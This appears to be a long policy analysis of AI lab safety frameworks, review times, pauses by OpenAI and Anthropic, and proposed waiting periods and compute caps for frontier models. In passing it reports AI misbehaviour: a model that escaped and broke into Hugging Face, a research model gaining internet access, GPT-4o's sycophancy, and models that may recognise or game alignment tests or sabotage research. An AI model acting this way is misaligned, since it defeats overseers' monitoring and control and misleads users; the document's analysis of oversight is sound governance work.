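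OpenAI's update is the only one of the four cases in which the company describes overruling a warning before release, and it also lacked the necessary test. The caching bug and the length limit got through because nobody had run a test that would have exposed them. The effort setting was a deliberate trade-off that customers disliked. No company describes a deadline that cut testing short in any of these cases.

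The companies wrote these accounts themselves and may have understated how much they rushed, since a gap in the tests is less embarrassing to admit. Still, several weeks of testing for one line of a prompt does not suggest haste. Making each review a week or two longer, with the same tests and the same decision-makers, would probably have prevented at most one or two of the four faults.

The pace of development may also have helped hide the caching bug. The bug went unnoticed partly because other experiments were running at the same time, and partly because many employees were using a version built for testing new features. A team that changes its product less often would have fewer experiments to interfere with one another. A manager who checks only whether each change had enough review time would miss this problem, because it doesn't appear in any single change's schedule.

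Two of the four changes, a setting and a few words of instruction, can also seem too minor to need a full review. Changes of this kind have caused worse trouble at other companies. paddo describes a November 2025 outage at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. A change to database permissions produced an oversized file that crashed the program reading it, and the disruption lasted nearly six hours. Microsoft's Azure Front Door service failed for eight and a half hours in October 2025 after customer settings exposed a dormant bug. The service had a staged rollout and a saved working version, but no test that covered two versions of its control system together.

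Four cases are too few to show how often haste causes harm, and all four involve faults that users noticed and the companies chose to explain publicly. A security hole missed in a rushed review may go undetected until an attacker finds it.

### Harms that remain after a rollback

A rollback restores the old version of a product, but it can't reverse what people or programs did while the faulty version was running. Someone who rashly quit a job because GPT-4o encouraged it would not have gotten the job back when OpenAI restored the old model. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the update led one in 100,000 of them to do something they regretted, that would be 5,000 people. The real number is unknown, but with this many users, even a rare harm can affect many people within a few days.

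Similarly, Anthropic's fixes improved the code Claude Code wrote afterward, but any poor code it had already written stayed in customers' projects until somebody found it.

Software engineers have long dealt with changes that can't be undone. paddo lists deleted database columns, sent emails, payments and app updates already on people's phones. The makers of Sora's Android app, for example, could publish a corrected version but couldn't take the old one back from everyone who had installed it. Some leaks can't be undone either. A company can replace a stolen password, but it can't make strangers forget private messages or delete their copies of its source code. It also can't recall a model's weights after releasing them for download.

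Engineers can sometimes make such a change reversible by preparing for failure. They can add a new database column and keep the old one until they are sure the new one works, or, before any payment goes out, write the program that would correct a wrong one. This preparation takes time before release, and a one-day schedule puts pressure on engineers to cut that time.

With agents, more of a lab's features can have irreversible effects. For example, an agent with access to email can send the wrong file to a customer. Staged release exposes fewer people to such a mistake, but the mistake is just as serious for each of them. If a product has 10 million users, a cautious first stage of 1% still reaches 100,000 people.

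Labs could therefore decide how long to review a feature based on what irreversible actions it can take. A new keyboard shortcut can go out the same afternoon, because users will report a fault and engineers can remove the shortcut. A feature that sends messages, spends money or deletes files needs more checking before anyone outside the lab uses it, even if it took only a few lines of code. Rolling back a release does not help with harm that a model causes inside the lab, as in the break-in at Hugging Face.

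## Rules on review time, and decisions to delay

The leading labs' written rules mostly leave the length of a review to the people in charge of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) set out which events start a review and what the company has to establish before going ahead.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
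|---|---|---|---|
| What starts an evaluation | thresholds of ability, and a regular risk report | a new frontier model, a much stronger agent, or a major change in how people can use an existing model | the first outside release of a new frontier model, and later versions that are clearly more capable |
| Timing | a risk report every three to six months | no minimum testing period | no fixed period, but tests may become more frequent if progress speeds up |
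| Who decides | the Responsible Scaling Officer determines how a model changes the risk | the chief executive or a delegate | internal governance bodies |
| Effect of rivals' conduct | Anthropic aims to follow its strictest recommendations if it is confident that rivals do too | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under certain conditions | Google considers rivals' models when it judges the added risk of its own |

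### What starts a review

OpenAI's framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, and to agents for internal use if they are substantially more capable than earlier ones. It also applies to a major new feature on an existing model if the earlier safety reports no longer fit, so a feature can require a full review even if the weights stay the same. The company's Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases, but someone first has to recognise that the feature is significant, and a team that ships several features a week may not think to ask about each one.

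When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it cited more frequent releases as a reason for using tests that scale. Every covered model goes through automated evaluations. Slower work, such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, follows if the advisory group wants more evidence. This is a sensible way to handle many small releases as long as the automated tests still work. If models have become too capable for the tests to measure, or can recognise when they are being tested, the group may see a reassuring score and skip the slower work that would have revealed the problem.

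Google carries out a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another only if it is meaningfully more capable and the difference could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. Google's staff compare each version with the last one that had a full assessment, not with the last one released. This is useful when updates are frequent, because several small improvements can add up to a large one.

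The framework also leaves a margin for progress between assessments. Google sets alert thresholds to warn it before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Suppose an alert is 12 points below that level on some test, and scores rise by 2 points a month. Google then has six months to respond. If scores rise twice as fast, it has three. The framework allows Google to respond to faster progress by testing more often or moving the alert, but doesn't require it to.

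Anthropic's risk reports cover all its public models, and internal ones that it thinks add significant risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Scheduled reviews can therefore cover models that the company never releases. But Anthropic releases a model about every 44 days, so two to four come out between reports. Customers have only the system cards for those models until the next report.

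### Thresholds for the speed of progress

Anthropic and OpenAI also have thresholds for very fast AI progress. Anthropic's is double the normal rate, or two years' usual progress in one year. If a normal year multiplied effective computing power (a measure that combines more computing with better methods) by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81.

Anthropic compares the current pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the change. The threshold applies even if the pace has not yet doubled, as long as Anthropic expects it to.

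OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher than Anthropic's. One way to reach it is for a model to bring about a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace lasting several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies a normal time of about 20 weeks. METR's central estimate for Anthropic, a doubling, would be at Anthropic's threshold and far below OpenAI's, although the two companies don't measure exactly the same thing.

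If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. At its own threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep complete logs of critical development work, assess alignment systematically and get outside review of its risk reports. Those measures could improve a review, but none would by itself give reviewers more time.

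### Who can ask for more time

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the chief executive or a designee decides. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster". This prevents a slow review from holding up a harmless release, but it also means that reviewers who need another week can only request it. A committee of the board can review the decision, but only the full board can reverse it. The committee's chair has testified that it has twice formally requested a delay.

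In April 2026, Anthropic gave more influence to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. According to Anthropic's list of updates, version 3.2 of its policy lets the trust request an external review of a risk report and requires the trust's approval of the reviewers. This could improve the review, but it doesn't give the trust a veto over a launch date. Google added a governance section to its framework the same month. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the new version, calls that section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

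### What a rival's release changes

If another company releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards. It must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google considers which capabilities and safeguards other public models already have. It reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if similar models have few safeguards.

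That reasoning can be correct for a single release, since a filter on one model achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. It works less well when every lab uses it, because each new model may add only a little risk compared with the others while the total keeps growing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

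These provisions concern the strength of a lab's safeguards, not the number of days it spends testing. But simple safeguards take less time to build and test than elaborate ones, so a rival's release could still shorten a review.

### Anthropic's former commitment to pause

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised to bring the risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, even if that meant pausing. It then replaced this policy with version 3.0, which separates the company's own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations on its own.

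Anthropic argued that if a careful lab stopped while others continued, the least careful labs would set the pace of development, and the careful lab would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is reasonable, but the old promise was most useful in the situation the argument describes, when a lab has close rivals. A lab without close rivals can pause at little risk, even if it has promised nothing. A promise that depends on other labs is also hard to trigger. If three labs each wait until they are confident that the other two will hold back, none of them has to pause first.

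Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. However, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed for the company being unable to put the required safeguards in place immediately, and committed it to reducing the risk promptly in the meantime. The new policy adds public safety goals. According to GovAI, Anthropic accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company but says they are not hard commitments.

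### How visible the changes are

Anthropic announced the end of its commitment, but companies don't announce every change to a framework. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of the labs' frameworks. For each significant change, it checked whether a reader would have learned of the change from the company's own account of the revision.

In their accounts, the companies failed to identify 64% of the changes by a strict standard (confidence interval 59% to 69%) and 30% by a lenient standard, which also accepts a vague mention of the commitment or its type. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. By the strict standard, the companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment and 52% of those that strengthened one.

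AI models did much of the classification and all of the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently of Zhu. The study also covers commitments of every kind, so it doesn't show how often labs changed their rules on timing. Still, the gap between the strict and lenient figures shows that about a third of the changes were mentioned too vaguely for readers to know what had happened.

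With each revision of its policy, Anthropic now publishes a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu fully traced one of these revisions and found five significant changes among 61 commitments. All five appeared in the marked-up copy, but by the strict standard, a reader relying only on the company's summaries would have missed two. Readers still need time to study the copies, and Anthropic revised its policy more often than it released models. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, an average of one every 34 days.

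Clearer wording would also help. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, so a manager on a tight schedule can comply without pausing. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%, though the benchmark is demanding for a young industry and the scores predate Anthropic's new policy.

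### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to regulating testing time. Its guideline is at least 20 business days in most cases, which evaluators can cite when a lab offers them less. But the guideline isn't a fixed minimum, and companies choose whether to sign the code as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's 10 business days with Opus 5.5 therefore don't prove that Anthropic broke a rule, especially since other testers may have had longer.

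California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly regulate disclosure. Their deadlines, and the EU code's, concern different things:

| Rule | Period | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | at least 20 business days for most evaluations | testing |
| EU code of practice, as OpenAI applies it | a check every six months on whether a model's report needs updating | disclosure |
| California's SB 53 | 30 days to publish and justify a material change to a framework | disclosure |
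| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours to report a serious safety incident | disclosure |

The six-monthly check has an exception that matters more as releases speed up. OpenAI does not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Its releases from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 came an average of 49 days apart. At that pace, a check on a random day would fall within 30 days of the next release about 60% of the time. The exception saves OpenAI from rewriting a report it will soon replace. But customers may keep using the older model long after its successor appears, so its risks may remain.

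SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. It could therefore relax a rule, release a model under the new rule and explain the change almost a month later. Zhu notes that neither California nor the EU requires companies to list each changed commitment, and argues that such a list would help outsiders more than a general explanation.

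SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to promise less. A lab that commits to 20 days of outside testing risks a fine if it allows only 15, but if it commits only to "appropriate" testing, it can allow 5 days and argue that it kept its word. A legal minimum would remove that incentive, because companies could not avoid it by leaving it out of their frameworks.

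The RAISE Act, which New York's governor signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, starting in January 2027. The deadline could bring problems to light quickly, but it applies only after an incident has occurred. Neither the RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 sets a minimum time for testing a model before release.

### Limits from the US government

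In June 2026 the US government intervened in two releases. Anthropic shut off Fable 5 within days of launch, after the government imposed export controls because of a jailbreak, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only in restricted form. Neither restriction came from a waiting period in the companies' own frameworks.

The timing made a large difference to customers. Those who had started to build on Fable 5 lost a product they were using, whereas a restricted launch like GPT-5.6's mostly makes people wait for something they don't yet have. Delaying Fable 5's launch would have helped only if testers had spent the extra time attacking the safeguards that the public version depended on.

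### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's first pause affected training as well as release. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The evidence came from internal tests over the previous few days. After further tests, OpenAI concluded on 1 September, 25 days later, that Astra did meet the threshold.

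OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites the evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring.

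This was less than the halt that the framework prescribes for Critical models. OpenAI continued some Astra training and evaluation under stricter security, along with smaller training runs to study the models' behaviour. It had written in May that it sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that standard, the rule for Critical models should have applied to Astra from 7 August, though the company could argue that it had not yet confirmed the Critical level and was already specifying new safeguards.

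The framework was also out of date. OpenAI had expected to revise it before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it was still promising a revision. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. A rule that requires a lab to stop until it has specified safeguards is more useful if the lab has done some of that work in advance. Otherwise, its staff have to write the safety standard while an expensive training run is on hold.

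OpenAI acknowledged that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total in money or days. It said that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used for the inference it covers (running a model, as opposed to updating its weights). Constantin overstates this by describing it as a fifth of the machine. If OpenAI monitored half of its inference, for example, monitoring would add about 10% to its total inference computing, and a smaller percentage to the company's computing overall.

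OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what the model could do. The new rule therefore covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, even if no one has judged a particular run dangerous.

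OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. A research model had gained limited internet access, which OpenAI disclosed in November. The model gained this access about a month after the company described its stronger network controls, which suggests that the two-week pause in August was too short to make them reliable. During the second pause, OpenAI wrote that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

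OpenAI's November rules build some of these lessons into its regular process. Frontier training now runs without an internet connection. 日本時事新聞 reports that the system automatically stops a training job if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and that it can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also reviews a model before staff use it and again before public release.

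An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so using these controls to stop it within seconds may prevent harm that another week of tests would have missed. But they can stop only behaviour that a monitor or a person recognises as a problem, so the review before staff use still has to catch faults that look like normal work.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also cites the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards across the industry. Common standards would reduce the competitive disadvantage of pausing, since rivals would face the same requirements.

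### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before staff used it. A day is enough to run automated tests and investigate a few alarming results, but not to fix a fault and retest the model.

Anthropic later accepted a much longer delay, postponing the pretraining of a recent model by at least six weeks to improve security. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. The company has also adopted a 14-day wait.

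Amodei (2026) explains the reasoning behind such steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But he thinks companies need to slow down enough to get through the present period safely. He adds that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission, though he gives no figures.

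The six weeks were used for security, so testers didn't necessarily get more time with the finished model. But delaying only a launch widens the gap between internal and public models, and delaying pretraining has the advantage of avoiding this. If pretraining starts six weeks late and the rest of the schedule stays the same, staff and customers both get the model six weeks later.

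## Proposed waiting periods and models of their effect

A waiting period sets a fixed minimum time between training a model and a specified use of it. OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when to pause and for how long, and their rivals were free to carry on. If a law imposes the same minimum on every leading lab, none can get ahead by cutting its review short.

Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would temporarily bar a lab from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. The law is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. Anthropic has meanwhile adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to pressure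 from investors and competitors, and reports that Anthropic may lengthen it over time.

### What a rule has to settle

Other proposals differ on when the clock starts and what a lab can't do until the wait is over.

| Proposal | Minimum wait | Clock starts | What the lab can't do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | after training | use the model to make future frontier models more capable |
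| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days | after training | use the model for research on making future models more capable |
| Anna Wang | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | when the lab files the checkpoint's fingerprint with an auditor | use the checkpoint internally for anything except safety testing |
| AI Futures Project | perhaps 9 months | after training | use the model for AI research and development |
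| Jacob Brinton | no fixed length, ends at public release | – | use the model for internal research and development |
| California's SB 27 | not yet set | when the weights last changed | use the model, or what it produces, to advance frontier AI |

Amodei's wait blocks only capabilities research. A lab could still sell the model to customers on the first day, and its staff could use it to write product features. Anthropic also exempts safety and security work from its 14-day wait, according to Parekh. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), Wang would rule out every internal use except safety testing. Her version protects against more, since an agent with access to a company's systems can do damage whatever its task is.

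Wang would let the lab keep training the model during the wait. She argues that if training had to stop too, labs would set aside fewer checkpoints for testing, and better training methods would accumulate in the meantime, so a lab could make a larger jump once training resumed.

The fingerprint in Wang's proposal is a hash, a short string computed from a model's exact weights. Changing the weights changes the hash, so an auditor can check which checkpoint a lab is using without holding a copy of the model. A lab would file hashes of its checkpoints throughout training. After the first wait, its staff could always use a version that had reached the minimum age, such as 10 days, while training continued on the newest one.

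SB 27, a bill introduced in California on 8 December 2026, counts the waiting period from the last change to a model's weights. A lab that retrained its research model every two weeks could never complete a 60-day wait with the latest version, so it would have to keep an older version unchanged for research. Either rule would let evaluators test the same version that staff later use.

A rule also has to define which models it covers. Amodei's proposal covers those with "significantly greater capabilities". Wang's proposal covers a family of models as soon as one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete the waiting period, and it exempts models below a minimum level of ability. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example if a lab had trained a model that could counter another model already causing harm.

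In August, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggested a much longer wait. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They want to slow progress and to postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. On 5 December 2026, a nine-month rule would have limited Anthropic to using models finished by early March for this work, when its staff had only just received an early version of Mythos Preview.

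Brinton proposes that labs use only publicly released models for their own research, with no fixed waiting period. The public would then see the systems that were speeding up AI development. Brinton accepts that this would not slow progress enough on its own. The rule could also shorten reviews, because each day of testing before release would delay the lab's research as well as its sales. A lab that withheld a model from the public because of its hacking skills could not use it for research either.

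### Why a 60-day wait does not simply add 60 days

During a wait, researchers keep working with the previous model. The delay to their research therefore depends on how much faster they would have worked with the new one.

Suppose a lab needs 160 days to develop its next model at today's speed, and each new model doubles the speed of research once staff can use it. Each later model takes the same amount of work as the first. These are the days on which the next four models would be ready:

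| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Second | 240 | 247 | 270 |
| Third | 280 | 294 | 340 |
| Fourth | 300 | 321 | 380 |

The 60-day wait delays the second model by only 30 days, because researchers using the older model still get half as much done as they would with the new one. In general, if a new model makes research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by *w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days. A 60-day wait therefore causes a 10-day delay if the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, and a 40-day delay if it makes research 3 times as fast.

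These delays add up over successive models, but long waits eventually lose some of their effect. In the example, researchers finish the fourth model 40 days after the third, when the wait on the third still has 20 days left. Those 20 days do not delay the fourth model.

If models improve in many small steps, a short wait of *w* days delays the end result by about *w* × ln *S*, where *S* is the factor by which research speeds up over the whole period. A tenfold speed-up would make the total delay about 2.3 times the wait. This approximation overstates the delay once research is fast enough for models to change a lot within a single wait.

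### Gould and Bostock's estimate

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model, which simulates how AI speeds up the development of better AI. They assumed that a lab waits after training each new frontier model before using it for research, and meanwhile uses the best model it has already deployed. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days.

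Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are small because the best deployed model is only slightly behind the newest one. As in the simpler example, the longer wait causes more delay in total but less per day of waiting. Each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay under the 14-day rule and 2.1 under the 60-day rule.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) multiplied 14 days by six generations of models to get a larger figure for Anthropic's rule, 84 days. The calculation assumes no progress during the waits, an assumption Häggström calls optimistic. If each generation made research 1.8 times as fast and work continued with the older model, six waits would delay progress by about 37 days, the same as in Gould and Bostock's simulation. The match is partly luck, since the number of generations is a guess.

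The AI Futures Project's own estimates are similar. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) looked at two earlier milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Wait | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automating most white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
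| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | – |

Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement does not independently confirm either one. Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions.

Lifland generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A law that started later would miss part of the speed-up. One that covered only large jumps would let labs use many intermediate versions immediately, which would shrink the gap between the newest model and the best permitted one.

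The delay would grow if new models became much better at research than their predecessors, or if the agency lengthened the wait. At 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, a wait of about 174 days would delay superintelligence by a year. The wait would probably have to be longer than that, because each extra day adds less delay than the one before. In his first essay on the subject, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and Gould and Bostock are right that a 60-day wait would fall far short of this in their model.

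Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining appears to have even less effect on progress. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because the lab's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

### Caps on research computing

Another way to slow progress is to limit how much of a lab's computing power goes to making models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, or runaway improvement driven by AI research, by about a year. That is roughly three times the delay that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait, though the two estimates measure delay to different end points.

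In an example by Larsen and Dean, a lab without a cap spends 64% of its computing power on such research. The formula Kwa used for research speed, labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, gives a rough estimate of the effect of a cut to 15%. If the researchers stayed equally productive, research would immediately slow to about 52% of its earlier speed. It might slow further, because the coding agents that help the researchers also need computing power.

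A wait has a smaller effect at first. If using an older model made researchers 20% less productive, the same formula would put research at about 88% of its earlier speed. But the loss grows as progress speeds up, because a model that is 60 days old falls further behind the newest one. A cap, by contrast, may become less restrictive over time, since 15% of a growing stock of chips can support a growing amount of research.

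In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Romeo Dean consider compute caps about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They think the best policy would combine the two, since a cap would slow research immediately and a waiting period would work better in the long term. They say they may change their minds, and that if one policy were much easier to introduce, they would support that one.

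How well each proposal works also depends on why research has sped up. METR attributed roughly 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab with more productive researchers would also buy more computing power for their experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. If that is right, much of the acceleration would continue even if a lab held back its newest model, and limiting research computing would reduce it more.

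SB 27 would introduce a cap and a waiting period from 1 April 2027. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think it could "quite optimistically" gain a year or so. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap or the length of the wait, so their estimate is a judgment about what the bill might become. They disclose that they advised one of the bill's sponsors.

### Slower progress and time for review

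A waiting period can give reviewers much more time without slowing progress much. In the worked example, the 60-day rule delays the fourth model by 80 days in total. Reviewers get 60 days with each new model before it helps build the next, compared with 24 hours for Mythos Preview.

The 14-day period in Anthropic's rule contains 10 business days. METR had the same amount of time with Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, but the EU code's guideline is 20 business days. A 60-day wait contains more than 40 business days, over twice the guideline. Fourteen days would be too short to find faults that appear only after an agent has run for three weeks.

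Exempting safety work from a waiting period can also help. Anthropic's wait gives safety and security teams two weeks to study the new model, or use it to improve their defences, before capability researchers can use it. In his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted capabilities to advance more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". A short head start partly serves that aim even if the wait barely changes when superintelligence arrives.

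More resources could also help safety researchers keep up without any delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modelled a lab that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Moving some of the customers' share to safety research, especially early on, cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk was lower, without changing when new capabilities arrived. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capability research, the best reduced the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

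The starting probabilities in Gan's model are assumptions, and its result depends on computing power reliably producing useful safety knowledge. If researchers lack a good method, more chips may only let them run a poor test more often. The model still gives a reason to judge a waiting period by more than how long it delays the most advanced systems.

### Would labs use the time well?

A lab could comply with a 60-day waiting period without testing the model at all. Even a lab that tested carefully throughout might learn little. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Models may also have learned to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. Several weeks of testing missed the fault even in a change as small as Claude Code's length limit.

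Supporters can reply by attaching conditions to the waiting period. Wang's rule requires safety testing throughout. Amodei's other proposals include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The government could also block a model's release or internal use. These measures would make the wait more useful because evaluators would have a right to examine the model and someone could act on their findings.

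A rule could instead end the wait when the lab met a safety condition. Labs could then release harmless models sooner and would have to hold dangerous ones longer, but labs and regulators would have to agree on what counted as safe. A fixed number of days has the advantage of not needing that agreement. A rule could also combine the two, with a fixed minimum wait followed by a decision based on the evidence.

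### Could labs avoid the wait?

A lab might try to avoid the wait by calling a strong new model a minor update or by splitting one large improvement into several small ones. Wang's rule makes the second tactic harder because it compares each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains add up. A lab that wrongly claimed a model was exempt would face a penalty, though Wang doesn't specify its size.

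A larger loophole in SB 27 is that its wait covers only models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Lifland and colleagues warn that training methods are improving so fast that a new model just below this limit could outperform the older, larger models that a lab could use after a wait of several months. A lab could then do its research with a series of these smaller models without ever waiting. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

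Labs could also hand research to smaller companies that the bill doesn't cover and get the results back later, or they could break the rule in secret. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nobody can enforce a delay on internal use without checking how a lab uses its computing power, because the lab could run the banned model on unmonitored chips.

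Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such checks might work. A lab would log details of its computing jobs, such as the user, the model and the data. It would then classify the work and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. Dean and Larsen think determined cheating would defeat this basic system, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

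A 6% error matters less for a cap on computing power than for a ban on using a particular model. A lab that exceeded a 15% cap by a few percentage points would still have slowed down a lot. But a few percent of a large lab's computing power might be enough for staff to get suggestions for experiments from a banned model, then run them openly with permitted tools. So auditors would need records of what each model was used for, as well as total computing use. SB 27 would not require independent verification of the labs' reports until October 2028, 18 months after its limits took effect.

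### Rivals and unequal costs

Chinese labs may not wait if American labs do. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese labs kept their current pace, Lifland's delay of 3.5 to 5 months would shrink a lead of that size to between 1 and 8.5 months.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US has room to slow frontier AI development because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, that computing power would let the US run more AI researchers and experiments than China. This advantage would last longer than a lead of a few months, provided that export controls keep advanced chips out of China. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to copy or steal.

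These are good arguments for a wait of two or three months, but not for an arbitrarily long one. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei also wants coordination with China.

Within the US, a waiting period would hurt the leading lab most. If the rule applied only to models that advance the frontier, a company catching up might not have to wait at all. If it covered only a lab's internal use, customers could use a newly released model for AI research before the lab's own researchers could. Extending the wait to customers would remove that advantage, but someone would have to check how thousands of customers were using the model.

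Smaller competitors could also suffer. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term refers to companies shaping rules to benefit themselves, often by making it harder for others to compete. The charge deserves attention because Anthropic recently sold shares to the public and would gain if regulation held back its rivals.

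However, the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm. A company seeking protection from regulation would be unlikely to ask for either. Sacks's objection is stronger against the mandatory tests and audits, because a small company approaching the frontier would find their costs harder to bear. Complying with a waiting period costs little, and the lab with the best unreleased model has the most to lose from it.
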